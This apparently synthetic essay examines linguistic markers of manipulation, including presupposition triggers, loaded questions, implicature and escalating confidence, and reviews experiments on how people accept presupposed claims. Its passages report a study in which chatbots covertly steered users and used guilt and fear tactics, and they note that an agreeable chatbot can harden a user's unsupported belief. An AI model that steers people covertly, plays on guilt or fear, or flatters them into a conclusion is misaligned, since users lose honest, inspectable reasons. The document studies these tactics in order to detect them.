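# Linguistic markers of manipulation in persuasive dialogue and how people detect them

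## What makes persuasion manipulative and what a marker can show

Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes or does by communicating with them. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or weakens the listener's reasoning instead of engaging it. A friend might try to persuade you to take a job by listing its advantages, but most people would call it manipulative if the friend kept repeating that everyone will think less of you if you turn it down. Some manipulation leaves traces in language, called linguistic markers. A speaker may slip a disputed claim into a question as if everyone had already agreed to it, grow steadily more certain while offering nothing new, or insist that the decision cannot wait. These markers matter in conversations between people, and now also in conversations with chatbots, which can talk at length and adjust their approach to each reply.

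### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

Writers use "persuasion" in a narrow and a broad sense. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses it only for changing people's minds with reasons they can inspect and reject, which excludes manipulation. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, use it to cover rational persuasion (appeals to evidence and argument), manipulation, and the many acts that mix the two. The broad sense is more useful for reading real conversations, because a reader can call a message persuasive before deciding whether it is manipulative.

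Suppose one partner wants the other to clean the house. "There's mould behind the sink and it's your week" gives two reasons that the other partner can check. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, imagine the first partner falsely announcing that their mother is coming to visit. This is deception, the deliberate planting of a false belief, which they, like El-Sayed and colleagues, count as a special case of manipulation. A heavy sigh and "I'll do it myself, as always" works through guilt and may plant no false belief. "Clean it or I'm leaving" is coercion. In Susser and colleagues' account, a coercer constrains the other person's options until only one rational course remains, but leaves their ability to reason intact.

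Deception doesn't quite fit the idea of bypassed reasoning, since the partner who expects a visitor reasons well from a false premise. El-Sayed and colleagues deal with this by including misrepresentation in their definition. They count an AI output as manipulative if it is likely to change or reinforce what people believe, prefer or do, if it does this by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, and if the way it does this is likely to damage the quality or independence of their decisions.

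*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) sets out a deeper problem with "bypassing". If the word means that the target doesn't deliberate at all, almost nothing qualifies except subliminal advertising as people commonly (and probably wrongly) imagine it. Guilt trips, nagging and emotional blackmail would not count. If it means any influence other than rational argument, it includes graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview. One can widen "reason" to include fitting emotions, but then somebody has to decide which emotional appeals are fitting, which was more or less the original question. This is why the definition above includes "or weakening". Several philosophers now hold that the manipulator uses the target's deliberation and makes it worse. They still have to explain which reasons the target ought to have responded to.

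Some philosophers treat manipulation as trickery, which induces a faulty belief, a misplaced emotion or attention to the wrong thing. Others treat it as pressure that stops short of coercion. The trickery account explains how Iago manipulates Othello but has trouble with a teenager who nags for a phone, since nobody is being fooled. The pressure account can explain the nagging but has trouble with Iago. The philosopher Robert Noggle tries to combine the two by arguing that manipulators always induce a mistake, either a faulty state of mind or a choice against one's own better judgement. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen thinks no definition will work and that influence ranges from clearly manipulative to clearly innocent with no boundary in between.

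Real conversation most resembles Cohen's account. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that their distinction "is hard to sustain in practice", and give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound evidence about exercise but also shames the client about their body. So it makes more sense to ask whether a particular message is manipulative than whether the coach is.

### Intent, concealment or carelessness

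The main disagreement is about what the manipulator or the victim must be thinking or feeling for persuasion to count as manipulative. The philosopher Anne Barnhill gives an example. Janice has booked a trip to New York, but her father, Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous. Over a weekend he keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, and she cancels. Mike knew this would make her feel extremely guilty, and he thought she should feel that way.

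Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally and covertly exploits a weakness in how the target makes decisions, and the target neither notices nor could easily notice. They reason that people can weigh an influence along with other considerations only if they notice it. When someone seems to tempt or guilt another person openly, Susser and colleagues suspect that the speaker usually tried to hide the strategy and failed. Strictly, on their view, manipulation succeeds only if the target is unaware of it, so if Janice saw exactly what her father was doing, he did not manipulate her, though he may have tried.

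In *(Online) Manipulation*, the philosopher Klenk thinks the concealment view gets this case wrong, because Mike's guilt trip can be obvious and still be manipulative. Worse, the view makes manipulation depend on whether the victim notices it. If Janice had spotted the trick, it would not have counted as manipulation, even though Mike would have said the same words. Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence, in which the speaker uses a certain method to try to get someone to do, think or feel something, and disregards whether that method reveals to the listener any reasons there may be for it. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) changed "careless" to "indifferent" because people kept picturing somebody lazy, and many manipulators plan with great care.

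Scholars also disagree about how much intent either view should require. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that an aim plus recklessness about the means is enough, and that manipulators need not be aware of their own aim. Kate Manne describes a woman who makes neglectful relatives feel guilty by showering them with extravagant gifts, though she doesn't consciously intend to. Small children and software raise the same difficulty. El-Sayed and colleagues leave intent out of their definition and consider only what an output is likely to do. Klenk's later version replaces intent with function, so a recommender system built to hold attention can manipulate even if nobody at the company meant it to.

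If manipulation requires intent, a reader who has only the transcript of that weekend needs to know Mike's motive, which the transcript doesn't contain unless he confesses. If it requires concealment, the reader needs to know what Janice noticed. If she said "stop guilt-tripping me," that would show he had failed to hide what he was doing, but her silence wouldn't show whether he had succeeded.

Carelessness is easier to look for. Klenk suggests comparing the speaker's method with the one a speaker would choose in order to reveal reasons, and a reader can partly do this. When Janice asks how dangerous New York really is, a reader can check whether Mike answers with crime figures or with more about her mother's nerves. But some manipulation would pass this check. Klenk borrows from the philosopher Moti Gorin the example of a politician who offers voters rational arguments only because she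 thinks arguments will win. On the indifference view she is manipulating them, but a transcript of her speeches would show no sign of it.

El-Sayed and colleagues' definition requires the least information beyond the transcript, since a reader can at least judge how a sentence is likely to affect a listener's reasoning. But it covers the sincerely frightened father as well as the scheming one. That seems acceptable for judging whether Janice changed her mind for good reasons, but it makes the definition a poor basis for deciding how much to blame Mike.

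### From a marker to a probability

A transcript preserves wording and the order of turns, but it mostly leaves out motive, tone, and what the speakers knew beforehand. The same words can therefore be honest or manipulative. When a travel agent says "You need to decide today," that is useful information if the fare expires at midnight and a trick if it doesn't. Rüdiger and Dayter (2025), in *Persuasion and Influence in Linguistic Research*, argue more generally that no linguistic form is persuasive in itself, and that forms become persuasive only in context. So a marker can only be a feature of wording or sequence that is more common in manipulative talk than in honest talk, which makes it evidence of manipulation but not proof.

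The strength of such evidence has a standard measure, the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. If a phrase turns up in 30% of manipulative messages and 10% of honest ones, finding it carries a likelihood ratio of 3. If it turns up equally often in both, the ratio is 1 and the phrase is worthless as a marker, however sinister it sounds. The ratio then combines with whatever the reader believed beforehand by a simple rule:

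posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a one-in-ten chance is odds of 1 to 9. The prior odds are those before seeing the marker, and the posterior odds are those after.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind experiment that counted manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear, in a chatbot's replies to people discussing public policy. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies when the chatbot was instructed to use them, and in 8.8% when it was not. The likelihood ratio is 30.3 / 8.8, or about 3.4. Suppose that one in ten replies in a large collection was written under the instruction to manipulate, and that a reply drawn at random contains one of the tactics. The odds that it was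 written under the instruction rise from 1/9 to 3.4/9, which raises the probability from 10% to about 28%. The reply is still more likely than not to have come from the chatbot without the instruction. If half the collection had been written under the instruction, the same marker would have raised the probability from 50% to 77%.

The absence of a marker is much weaker evidence than its presence. Replies without any of the tactics made up 69.7% of one group and 91.2% of the other, a ratio of about 0.76. If a reply has a 10% chance of coming from the first group, finding none of the tactics in it lowers that chance only to about 8%.

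The ratio of 3.4 compares chatbots instructed to use the tactics with chatbots that were not, but both had a covert goal of moving the person towards one side. It therefore doesn't show how manipulators differ from honest advisers, and a reader who considers hidden influence manipulative might count both groups as manipulative. Multiplying the ratios for several markers found together is valid only if, among honest speakers and among manipulative speakers separately, one marker doesn't make another more likely. Fear and urgency don't meet this condition, because they also occur together in honest speech, as when a doctor suspects a stroke.

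The prior is also uncertain, because nobody has a good figure for how much ordinary talk is manipulative. Noggle (1996) remarks in *Manipulative Actions* that even people who would never steal or assault often manipulate their friends and families, which is a reason not to set the prior near zero. It should also depend on the situation, and be higher for a stranger who wants a bank transfer than for a librarian recommending a novel. When software scans mostly honest messages, a low prior can mean that most of its alarms are false.

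### Common ground, and three ways to put a claim into it

Many markers concern how a claim entered a conversation. Describing this requires the idea of common ground, which is what the participants treat as accepted by all of them for the purposes of the conversation. People can have the same information without it being common ground. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024), Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow and separately emails Barney the same thing. Both men know she is coming, but neither knows that the other does. If she emails them jointly instead, her visit becomes common ground between them, and either can mention it to the other without explanation.

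In *Common Ground*, the philosopher Stalnaker (2002) defines a proposition as common ground when everyone accepts it for the purpose of the conversation, everyone believes that everyone accepts it, and so on. Acceptance here is weaker than belief, because to accept something is to treat it as true for some reason, which may be convenience. In one of Stalnaker's cases, Alice tells Bob that the man drinking a martini is a philosopher. Bob knows that the glass holds Perrier, but he doesn't correct her because the drink is beside the point and the correction would derail the conversation. It is now common ground that the man is drinking a martini, even though he isn't. The error is harmless in this case, but a false claim that matters a great deal can become common ground in the same way.

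A speaker can state a claim, imply it or take it for granted. Suppose a plumber quoting for a job wants the customer to think the last plumber charged too much. If the plumber says, "Your last plumber overcharged you," the natural reply is to ask how the plumber knows. The plumber can instead imply it by saying, "Your last plumber charged you £90 to change a washer." Every word may be true, but the customer draws the conclusion, and the plumber can later deny having said it. Drivers rely on the same deniability when they ask a traffic officer whether there is some way to settle the matter right now, without openly offering a bribe. The plumber can also take the overcharging for granted by asking, "Did you complain when your last plumber overcharged you?" Whether the customer answers yes or no, the overcharging goes unchallenged. To challenge it, the customer has to dispute what the question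 assumes, which takes more effort than answering and can seem rude.

Linguists call a claim of this last kind a presupposition, and most presuppositions are harmless. Stalnaker's example is "I have to pick up my sister at the airport", said to someone who did not know the speaker had a sister. Even a listener who objects that the sister could take a bus will come away believing that she exists. This is harmless because people know whether they have sisters, and the listener has no reason to doubt the speaker. The plumber's claim, however, is disputable and serves the plumber's interest. According to Rüdiger and Dayter, listeners are less likely to question what a speaker conveys implicitly, which would give a manipulator a reason to prefer the second and third versions to the first.

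Here too, the transcript alone can be misleading. If the customer had complained about the bill on the phone the day before, the overcharging was already common ground, and the plumber was only referring back to it. A reader who sees only today's conversation would find a marker even though the plumber had done nothing underhand.

Markers of manipulation fall roughly into three groups. Unstated premises are claims that a speaker treats as already accepted instead of opening them to discussion. Misreported strength of evidence makes a claim sound better or worse supported than it is, for instance when a speaker grows more confident without new facts or presents a lopsided dispute as an even one. Pressure is wording that makes disagreement feel shameful, dangerous or too slow. One sentence can contain all three. A salesman who says "You're certain to regret it if you make that mistake again,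 and the offer ends tonight" takes an earlier mistake for granted, claims a certainty he may not have, and sets a deadline.

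## How presuppositions slip claims into a conversation

"Have you stopped smoking?" is a question about the present, but it also conveys that the listener used to smoke. This second claim is a presupposition, and "stopped" is its trigger, the word or construction that carries it. If the claim was not already in the common ground and the listener answers without objecting, the listener has silently accepted it, which is called accommodation. Accommodation matters when the listener would have questioned the claim had the speaker stated it, though researchers disagree about how much it then affects what people believe.

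### From trigger to common ground

The philosopher David Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, compared a conversation to a baseball game. What a player may do next depends on the game's score, which for Lewis includes the strikes, balls and outs as well as the runs. A conversation's score includes the claims that the participants currently take for granted. "The king of France is bald" is acceptable only if they take for granted that France has exactly one king.

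Conversation differs from baseball in how it treats a missing requirement. A batter who walks to first base after only three balls has broken the rules, and walking there doesn't produce the missing fourth ball. But if a speaker says something that requires a presupposition nobody has yet granted, the presupposition "springs into existence", as Lewis puts it, and the remark becomes acceptable. Under this rule of accommodation, the presupposition joins the conversational score when the remark is made, other things being equal and within certain limits. The main limit is that nobody objects, for example by replying "But France has three kings!"

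The rule explains why it is odd to say "All Fred's children are asleep, and Fred has children." The listener has already granted that Fred has children before the speaker asserts it. The rule also explains why speakers compete over the score. Lewis mentions two debaters who each try to get the other to presuppose parts of the case they are making.

Stalnaker thinks ordinary reasoning is enough to explain why listeners go along with presuppositions. In his example, Alice tells Bob that she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport.

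1. Alice's remark is an obvious event. Both of them know that she made it, and each knows that the other knows.
2. Both speak English and expect each other to speak appropriately. So they both recognise that Alice takes it to be common ground that she has a sister.
3. Bob assumes that Alice knows whether she has a sister, so he comes to believe that she has one.
4. Alice treats the claim as shared and Bob now believes it, so it really is shared.

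Alice only needs the claim about the sister to be common ground just after she speaks, and she can reasonably expect that it will be. She isn't pretending that Bob already knew.

A manipulator can gain something at the third step. When the plumber asks "Did you complain when your last plumber overcharged you?", the first two steps are the same as they were for Alice. The third requires the customer to trust that the plumber knows about the earlier bill and is being honest about it, but the wording of the question doesn't draw attention to this need for trust.

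Bob could also let a claim pass without believing it, as he did when Alice mistook Perrier for a martini. In a transcript, this silence looks the same as that of someone who has been deceived.

Either way, the conversation has narrowed. *What is Presupposition Accommodation?* (von Fintel, 2000) describes the common ground as all the ways the world might be, given what the participants take for granted. When they accept an assertion, they discard the possibilities in which it is false. They also discard possibilities when they accommodate a presupposition, but no one has proposed that they do so. After the plumber's question, the two of them are talking only about situations in which the last plumber overcharged, unless the customer raises the possibility that the bill was fair.

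Some presuppositions are hard to accommodate. Stalnaker discusses the sentence "Tonight Sam is having dinner in New York too," said out of the blue. The listener already believes that other people are dining in New York, but "too" refers to somebody in particular, and the listener can't tell whom. Other presuppositions are too interesting to stay in the background. Stalnaker borrows from von Fintel the example of a daughter who tells her father she forgot to mention that she and her fiancé are moving to Seattle. Her father, who didn't know she had a fiancé, will understand her, but he is unlikely to treat the engagement as old news.

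### Common triggers and how to test for them

Many words and constructions can carry a presupposition. These are some of the commonest.

| Trigger | Example | Hidden claim |
|---|---|---|
| Definite description ("the", "your") | "The damage you caused will cost £200." | You caused damage. |
| Change-of-state verb ("stop", "begin", "continue") | "The council has begun to listen." | The council was not listening before. |
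| Factive verb ("know", "realise", "regret") | "He hasn't realised that the firm is failing." | The firm is failing. |
| "Again" | "Don't let your brother borrow money again." | Your brother has borrowed money before. |
| "Too" | "You should switch to us too." | Other people have switched, or should. |
| Temporal clause ("when", "before", "after") | "I sold my shares after the chairman lied." | The chairman lied. |
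| Comparative | "Dev is a bigger liar than his brother." | Dev's brother is a liar. |
| Loaded question | "Why did you hide the letter?" | You hid the letter. |

A factive verb, such as "realised", presupposes that the clause after it is true. Replacing "realised" with "said" in the third example would leave open whether the firm is failing.

Two tests, negation and questioning, separate what a sentence presupposes from what it states. Take the sentence "The council has stopped wasting money." Its negation is "The council has not stopped wasting money," and its question form is "Has the council stopped wasting money?" The original states that the waste is over, the negation states that it continues, and the question leaves the matter open, but all three take for granted that the council was wasting money at some point. A claim that survives both tests is a presupposition. "The council wasted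 money" states the claim outright, so negating the sentence denies the claim, and turning it into a question leaves the claim undecided.

The tests also show why a flat "no" is a weak defence. A councillor who answers "No, we haven't stopped" admits that the waste is continuing. The councillor has to deny the background claim separately, for instance by saying "We haven't stopped, because we never wasted any."

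These tests need some judgement, however. Stalnaker gives the example of a young man who says that he shouldn't complain about his grandfather's stories, since he may someday bore his own grandchildren with similar ones. "His own grandchildren" looks like a definite description, yet nobody concludes that he has grandchildren or ever will. In other cases a claim survives the tests mainly because the speaker would obviously know whether it was true. The tests can also show only that a speaker took something for granted, not whether the claim was false or whether the participants had already agreed on it.

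A loaded question presupposes something that the listener disputes or has not agreed to, so that every direct answer concedes it. "Why did you hide the letter?" is fair if the person has already admitted hiding it. Questions are an effective way to introduce a disputed claim because a listener who is busy thinking of an answer has less attention left to consider whether the claim is true.

Presuppositions are useful to advertisers and politicians. *Manipulative Shallow Processing Induced by Presuppositions and Topics* (Lombardi Vallauri, 2021) collects examples such as the slogan "It's time for your first Audi," which assumes there will be others. "Make America great again" presupposes that America was great and no longer is. In a corpus of about a million characters divided among eight kinds of text, implicit constructions carrying doubtful content made up 21% of the political speeches and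 0.08% of the university lessons. However, the count includes other implicit devices as well as presuppositions, and it depends on someone's judgment of which contents were doubtful. Comparing honest politicians with dishonest ones would also be more useful for identifying a marker of manipulation than comparing politicians with lecturers.

### Effects on what people notice and remember

In 1975 the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and Guido Zanni showed people a short film of a car accident. They then asked some viewers "Did you see a broken headlight?" and others "Did you see the broken headlight?" Only the second question presupposes that there was one. When the film showed no broken headlight, viewers who heard "the" were more likely to say they had seen one and less likely to say they didn't know. Because the questions differ by only one word, the result is hard to explain without the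 presupposition. It doesn't show that the viewers' memories had changed. They may have reasoned, much as Bob did about Alice's sister, that the questioner had presumably watched the film and would know.

Loftus also tested whether such claims last. In another 1975 experiment, people watched a film with no school bus in it and were then asked either "Did you see the children getting on the school bus?" or "Did you see a school bus in the film?" A week later, those asked the first question were more likely to report a bus. Giunta, Roccaforte and colleagues (2025) point out in *Presupposition* that this comparison is unfair. The first question is about the children and the second is about the bus, so viewers would be more likely to notice that the bus was missing when asked the second question, even if presuppositions had no special power.

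They tried to fix this in their own experiment. They showed 86 Italian adults a cartoon in which a cat wrecks a bathroom while its owner showers, then played them twenty spoken sentences to judge as true, false or "I don't know". Some sentences contained an error that the speaker either stated or presupposed. For example, the cartoon had no combs, but a participant might hear "There were combs, and the cat didn't like them", which states the error, or "The cat did not like the combs", which presupposes it. Each answer scored 1 if it was correct, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 if it was wrong. For definite descriptions like "the combs", presupposing the error instead of stating it lowered the average score by about 0.3. It made no real difference whether the speaker stressed the combs or the cat, although linguists had expected stress on the false part to alert people.

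A week later, all participants judged plain statements such as "There were combs." People who had heard an error presupposed in a temporal clause, such as "when the cat scratches its nose", scored 0.22 to 0.24 lower than people who had heard it stated. For definite descriptions the effect had faded to 0.18, which was not statistically significant, when the stress had fallen elsewhere in the sentence, and to nearly zero when it had fallen on the false part. So some presupposed errors still affected people's judgments a week later. But each participant judged only six of these errors, one for each combination of trigger and wording, so it would be unwise to conclude that the effect generally lasts longer for temporal clauses than for definite descriptions.

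The immediate effect also appears in children. In *Presupposition, assertion, and epistemic vigilance across development*, Giunta, Roccaforte and colleagues (2026) gave a similar task to 7-year-olds, 10-year-olds and adults. All three groups were more likely to accept a falsehood when the speaker presupposed it, and the 10-year-olds were especially prone to this when the false part was in the background of the sentence. Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025) report in *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions* that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, also have trouble rejecting false presuppositions.

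Readers can miss an error without absorbing the claim that contains it. In *Recalling presupposed information*, Masia, Garassino and colleagues (2023) asked 117 Italian speakers to read lightly edited tweets by politicians and say after each one whether it had contained a certain piece of information. Every tweet had, except in some decoy items. When a tweet stated the information outright ("The government approved the superbonus"), readers had an estimated 86% chance of being certain they had seen it. The chance fell to 54% when the tweet presupposed the information with a definite description ("The approval of the superbonus by the government"). With the verb "continue", the pattern was slightly reversed. The chance was 61% when the tweet said that someone continued to do something and 53% when it stated that they had done it and were still doing it, though this varied a good deal from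 reader to reader.

This result complicates the idea that presuppositions get claims into people's minds unnoticed. A reader who can't say whether a tweet mentioned the approval of the superbonus may have absorbed that information without noticing, as a manipulator would want, or may not have taken it in at all.

### Effects on persuasion and belief

Researchers in 2023 tested persuasion more directly, in three experiments in German. Participants read two-sentence advertisements or political statements and rated each on four seven-point scales for how motivating, trustworthy, influential and relevant it was. The researchers varied whether the second sentence contained a trigger and whether the first sentence supported the presupposed claim. When it did, readers had little left to accommodate.

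In the experiment on "too", a shampoo advertisement might tell readers that they too should replace plastic bottles. The sentence before it was either about environmentally conscious customers doing so, which gives "too" something to refer to, or only about the shampoo. The experiment on "again" used advertisements for non-prescription health products, such as one that makes up for an iron deficiency "again". The preceding sentence said either that hair and nail problems were often a sign of that deficiency or that they seldom were. The third experiment used 24 factive verbs and compared statements in which a politician knows or realises something with statements in which a politician claims it.

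| Trigger | Participants | Advantage over plain statement, without support | Advantage over plain statement, with support |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Too" | 124 | 0.234 | −0.090 (not significant) |
| "Again" | 83 | 0.328 | −0.257 |
| Factive verbs | 76 | 0.592 | 0.049 (not significant) |

Across both kinds of context, neither "too" nor "again" raised average ratings significantly (4.43 with "too" and 4.37 without it, 3.91 with "again" and 3.86 without it). "Again" raised ratings when the first sentence had not supported it and lowered them when it had, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. Factive verbs raised the overall average from 4.31 to 4.64, but this advantage came entirely from the cases without support.

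In all three experiments, triggers made a message more persuasive only when readers had to supply the missing claim themselves. The advantage was modest, at about a sixth of a standard deviation of the ratings for "too", a quarter for "again" and a half for factive verbs.

Some features of the design make the results less clear than they look. The version with "too" also addressed the reader as "you", which the plain version didn't, and this alone might make an advertisement more appealing (though it wouldn't explain why the advantage disappeared when the first sentence gave support). In the experiment on "again", the unsupportive sentence said that the deficiency was seldom the cause, rather than simply leaving out support. Most importantly, participants rated how persuasive the messages seemed, but nobody checked whether they came to believe that they lacked iron.

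The researchers also expected the advantage to be greater among people who cared about the topic. Participants with strong views on the environment, health or feminism gave higher ratings in general, but caring more did not reliably strengthen the effect of unsupported presuppositions.

The most direct evidence on whether people believe the presupposed claim itself comes from *The weight of words*, a conference poster by Peters, Çapar and colleagues (2025). They gave 200 people five short texts containing dubious claims, on topics such as the Nazca lines, the enormous ancient drawings on a plain in Peru. Some participants read a plain statement that the lines served as a solar calendar. Others read a sentence that presupposed it, for example that many people are still not aware that the lines served as a solar calendar. Everyone then rated the claim from "definitely false" to "definitely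 true".

The poster reports its results as Bayes factors, which are likelihood ratios for a whole set of data. Here, the Bayes factor is how many times more probable the ratings are if presupposing a claim affects its credibility than if it doesn't.

| Trigger | Difference from plain statement, in scale points | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| Factive verb | +1.4 | 0.33 |
| Counterfactual ("If the lines had not served…") | −0.8 | 0.31 |
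| Change-of-state verb | −6.0 | 2.26 |
| "Again" or "anymore" | −12.3 | 696 |

None of the four presupposition triggers made a claim more believable than stating it plainly. Readers found claims with "again" or "anymore" clearly less credible than plain statements. The result for change-of-state verbs points the same way, but its Bayes factor of 2.26 counts only as "anecdotal" evidence on the poster's scale. For factive verbs and counterfactuals, the data were about three times more probable if credibility did not differ from that of plain statements than if it did.

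People who knew something about a topic were slightly less inclined to accept the false claims, by about 3 scale points (a Bayes factor of 8.9), whether the claims were stated or presupposed. Caring about the topic did not offer this protection.

This may not contradict the German experiments, in which "again" had an advantage and factive verbs had a larger one, because the two sets of researchers measured different things. An advertisement can seem more persuasive as a whole because it is written as if readers already share its assumptions, even if they find those assumptions no more credible. The sentences also differed. Peters and colleagues put most of their triggers inside negative sentences, such as one in which the builders did not try to predict eclipses again after several failed attempts. In a follow-up with 204 people, they found that the surrounding construction also affects credibility,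 so the low figure for "again" may be partly due to the sentences it appeared in.

### Inattention or extra effort

Lombardi Vallauri attributes the power of presuppositions to shallow processing, meaning that listeners check presupposed claims less carefully than stated ones. An assertion is an obvious attempt to change the listener's mind, and people resist it much as they resist a sales pitch. A presupposition is presented as something the listener already knows, so there seems to be no reason to recheck it. People also trust conclusions that feel like their own more than claims that come from someone else. This habit is efficient when the information is already familiar, since a conversation would never get anywhere if people had to assert and assess everything, but manipulators exploit it by presupposing claims that are new to the listener.

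The standard illustration is the Moses illusion, which the psychologists Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson described in 1981. When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", most people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. Participants in the study had read the question aloud, so they had not just skipped the name.

It is less clear that presupposition causes people to miss the error. Giunta and colleagues object that the original study never compared the question with a version that stated the error outright. A later experiment compared two wordings and found that people caught the mistake more often in "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind on the Ark" than in "It was two animals of each kind that Moses took on the Ark." But these sentences emphasise different parts, so the comparison shows that people overlook errors more often in the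 unemphasised part of a sentence, which need not be a presupposition.

A more serious difficulty for shallow processing is that unsupported presuppositions seem to take more effort, when one would expect them to take less if listeners barely processed them. In the German eye-tracking experiment on factive verbs, readers spent an average of 3.8 seconds on a sentence with a factive verb when they had to supply the missing claim, and 2.6 seconds when the previous sentence had supplied it. Masia and colleagues review experiments that recorded electrical activity in the brain. In several of these, presuppositions that were new to the reader produced stronger signs of effort than the same content stated outright.

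Lombardi Vallauri attributes this to limited attention. Listeners have to process each piece of speech before the next one arrives. On this view, when a claim is presupposed and they don't already know it, filling in the missing background takes up attention they could have used to judge whether it is true.

That is plausible and would fit both sets of findings, but the experiments described here don't test it. The German researchers measured effort and persuasiveness but not whether readers checked the claims, and the Italian cartoon experiment measured checking but not effort. A good test would give listeners an extra mental task and see whether they missed more presupposed errors in particular. For now, the German finding that triggers persuade only when readers have something to accommodate counts mildly against the simplest version of shallow processing, in which a claim only has to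 look like old information to persuade. The finding isn't decisive, because readers have no resistance left to overcome when the previous sentence has just stated the claim.

The explanation may also vary from trigger to trigger. In the tweets, readers lost track of claims in definite descriptions and did slightly better with claims carried by "continue". Masia and colleagues suggest that this is because a verb like "continue" makes readers picture an earlier event, while a noun phrase requires only a vague impression. This doesn't seem to hold for all triggers that describe events, because temporal clauses also describe events, and in the cartoon experiment they were the triggers that still misled people a week later.

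### How much power presuppositions have

Müller's doctoral thesis, *The epistemic pragmatics of presupposition effects* (2024), argues that linguists have exaggerated the manipulative power of presuppositions. Those who treat accommodation as a mental bias tend to assume that it is automatic, is unconscious and leaves the listener with a new belief. Müller accepts that each of these can be true in a given case but denies that they always go together. All understanding of speech is largely automatic, so being automatic doesn't make accommodation special. Accommodation can also be conscious, as when a listener is surprised to learn that a colleague has a cat, thinks for a moment and decides to take the colleague's word for it.

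The third assumption is the one that matters for manipulation, and Müller uses the Moses illusion to challenge it. Nobody who answers "two" comes to believe that Moses built the ark. A similar riddle asks where to bury the survivors of a plane that crashes on the border between the United States and Mexico, and people who fall for it don't come to believe that survivors should be buried. In both cases, people understand the words loosely, taking "Moses" to mean some well-known biblical figure and "survivors" to mean the people on the plane. When the experimenters replaced Moses with Kennedy, most people noticed at once. Müller therefore distinguishes conscious accommodation, unconscious accommodation that doesn't create a belief, and unconscious accommodation that does, which is the only worrying kind.

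This is a good argument against using the Moses illusion as evidence of manipulation, and it agrees with Stalnaker's point that accepting a claim for a conversation doesn't mean believing it. But it depends on examples in which the listener already knows the truth and can recall it when asked. The viewers of the car accident film didn't know the truth, and neither does the plumber's customer. If people had accepted the false claims about the cartoon only for the sake of the conversation, those claims should have stopped affecting them once it ended, but the ones in temporal clauses still lowered their scores a week later. The risk is probably greatest when the listener has no independent view and some reason to think the speaker does.

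Müller also doubts that presuppositions are easy to disown. The linguist Anne Reboul imagines a job candidate who lost out to a colleague called John and tells the employer, "That's an excellent choice, especially now that he has stopped drinking." Reboul thinks the candidate could escape blame by saying they thought the employer already knew. Müller finds this unconvincing, because John's drinking is so relevant to whether he should get the job that nobody would mention it innocently.

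Some experimental evidence supports this scepticism. In a 2018 study cited by Müller, Diana Mazzarella and colleagues asked participants to imagine a supervisor whose employees had given false information about, for example, a missing projector. Participants were as ready to punish and distrust an employee who had presupposed the falsehood as one who had stated it, but they were more lenient towards one who had only implied it. So a presupposition may escape a listener's notice at the time, but a speaker who is caught gains little from not having stated the falsehood outright.

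### Implicature and vagueness

An implicature is a claim that a speaker implies without stating or presupposing it, as in "Your last plumber charged you £90 to change a washer." Lombardi Vallauri (2016), in *The “exaptation” of linguistic implicit strategies*, groups implicature with vagueness because both hide the content of a claim and leave the listener to fill it in. With a presupposition, the words usually contain the claim, but the speaker hides responsibility for introducing it.

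Negation distinguishes presupposition from implicature. "Your last plumber didn't charge you £90 to change a washer" removes both the charge and the suggestion that it was too high, whereas "You didn't complain when your last plumber overcharged you" still presupposes the overcharging. A speaker can also take back an implicature without contradiction, for instance by adding "which is reasonable for a Sunday night", but any such addition would contradict the word "overcharged". Implicature is therefore safer for a speaker who expects a challenge, which is consistent with the leniency that Mazzarella and colleagues found.

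Vagueness is harder to test for because there may be no definite claim to find. If a salesman says that "people have had problems" with a rival's boiler, one customer may imagine a leak and another an explosion, depending on what worries them most. The salesman has claimed very little, since almost every product has given someone trouble. Asking which people and what problems will usually show whether he has any evidence.

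## How confidence rises without new evidence

A presupposition can put a claim into the common ground in one sentence, but a claim can also get there over several turns, starting out tentative and becoming firmer each time someone mentions it. Suppose Tom and Leila find a damp patch on their ceiling, and Tom says the people upstairs might have a leak. Over supper he says "it's probably them", and by bedtime he says "it's obviously them, and you thought so too", though nobody has gone upstairs to ask.

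Hedges, such as "might", "perhaps" and "probably", lower the confidence a speaker expresses, while boosters, such as "obviously" and "undoubtedly", raise it. Confidence escalation is a rise in expressed confidence over a conversation that no new evidence explains. It can happen without any intent to manipulate, and speakers may convince themselves as much as their listeners. But a speaker can also do it deliberately to push a weak claim, leaving the listener with only the speaker's apparent confidence to judge it by.

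### How a tentative claim hardens

People easily drop hedges when they restate a claim. "The leak upstairs" is shorter than "the leak there might be upstairs", and as a definite description it presupposes that there is a leak. If Tom suggests that there might be a leak upstairs and later asks whether the neighbours should pay for "the leak upstairs", he is taking the leak for granted without ever having asserted it.

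Boosters are easier to notice, because a word like "obviously" raises the question of what makes the claim obvious. They can also make that question awkward to ask, since the listener would have to admit that the claim isn't obvious to them.

Repeating a claim can make people more confident in it, even if the wording never changes. A claim is easier to process the second time, and people tend to treat that ease as a sign of truth.

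Agreement is harder to spot, because it looks like support. When Leila says "could be", Tom counts her as a second person who suspects the neighbours, although she has only seen the same ceiling. Leila then notices how sure Tom has become and assumes he knows something. Each can now cite the other, so their only evidence, the damp patch, gets counted several times. A chatbot that tends to agree with its user can produce the same loop. It also generates each reply from text that includes its earlier replies, so it can treat its own guess as settled.

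### Measuring expressed confidence

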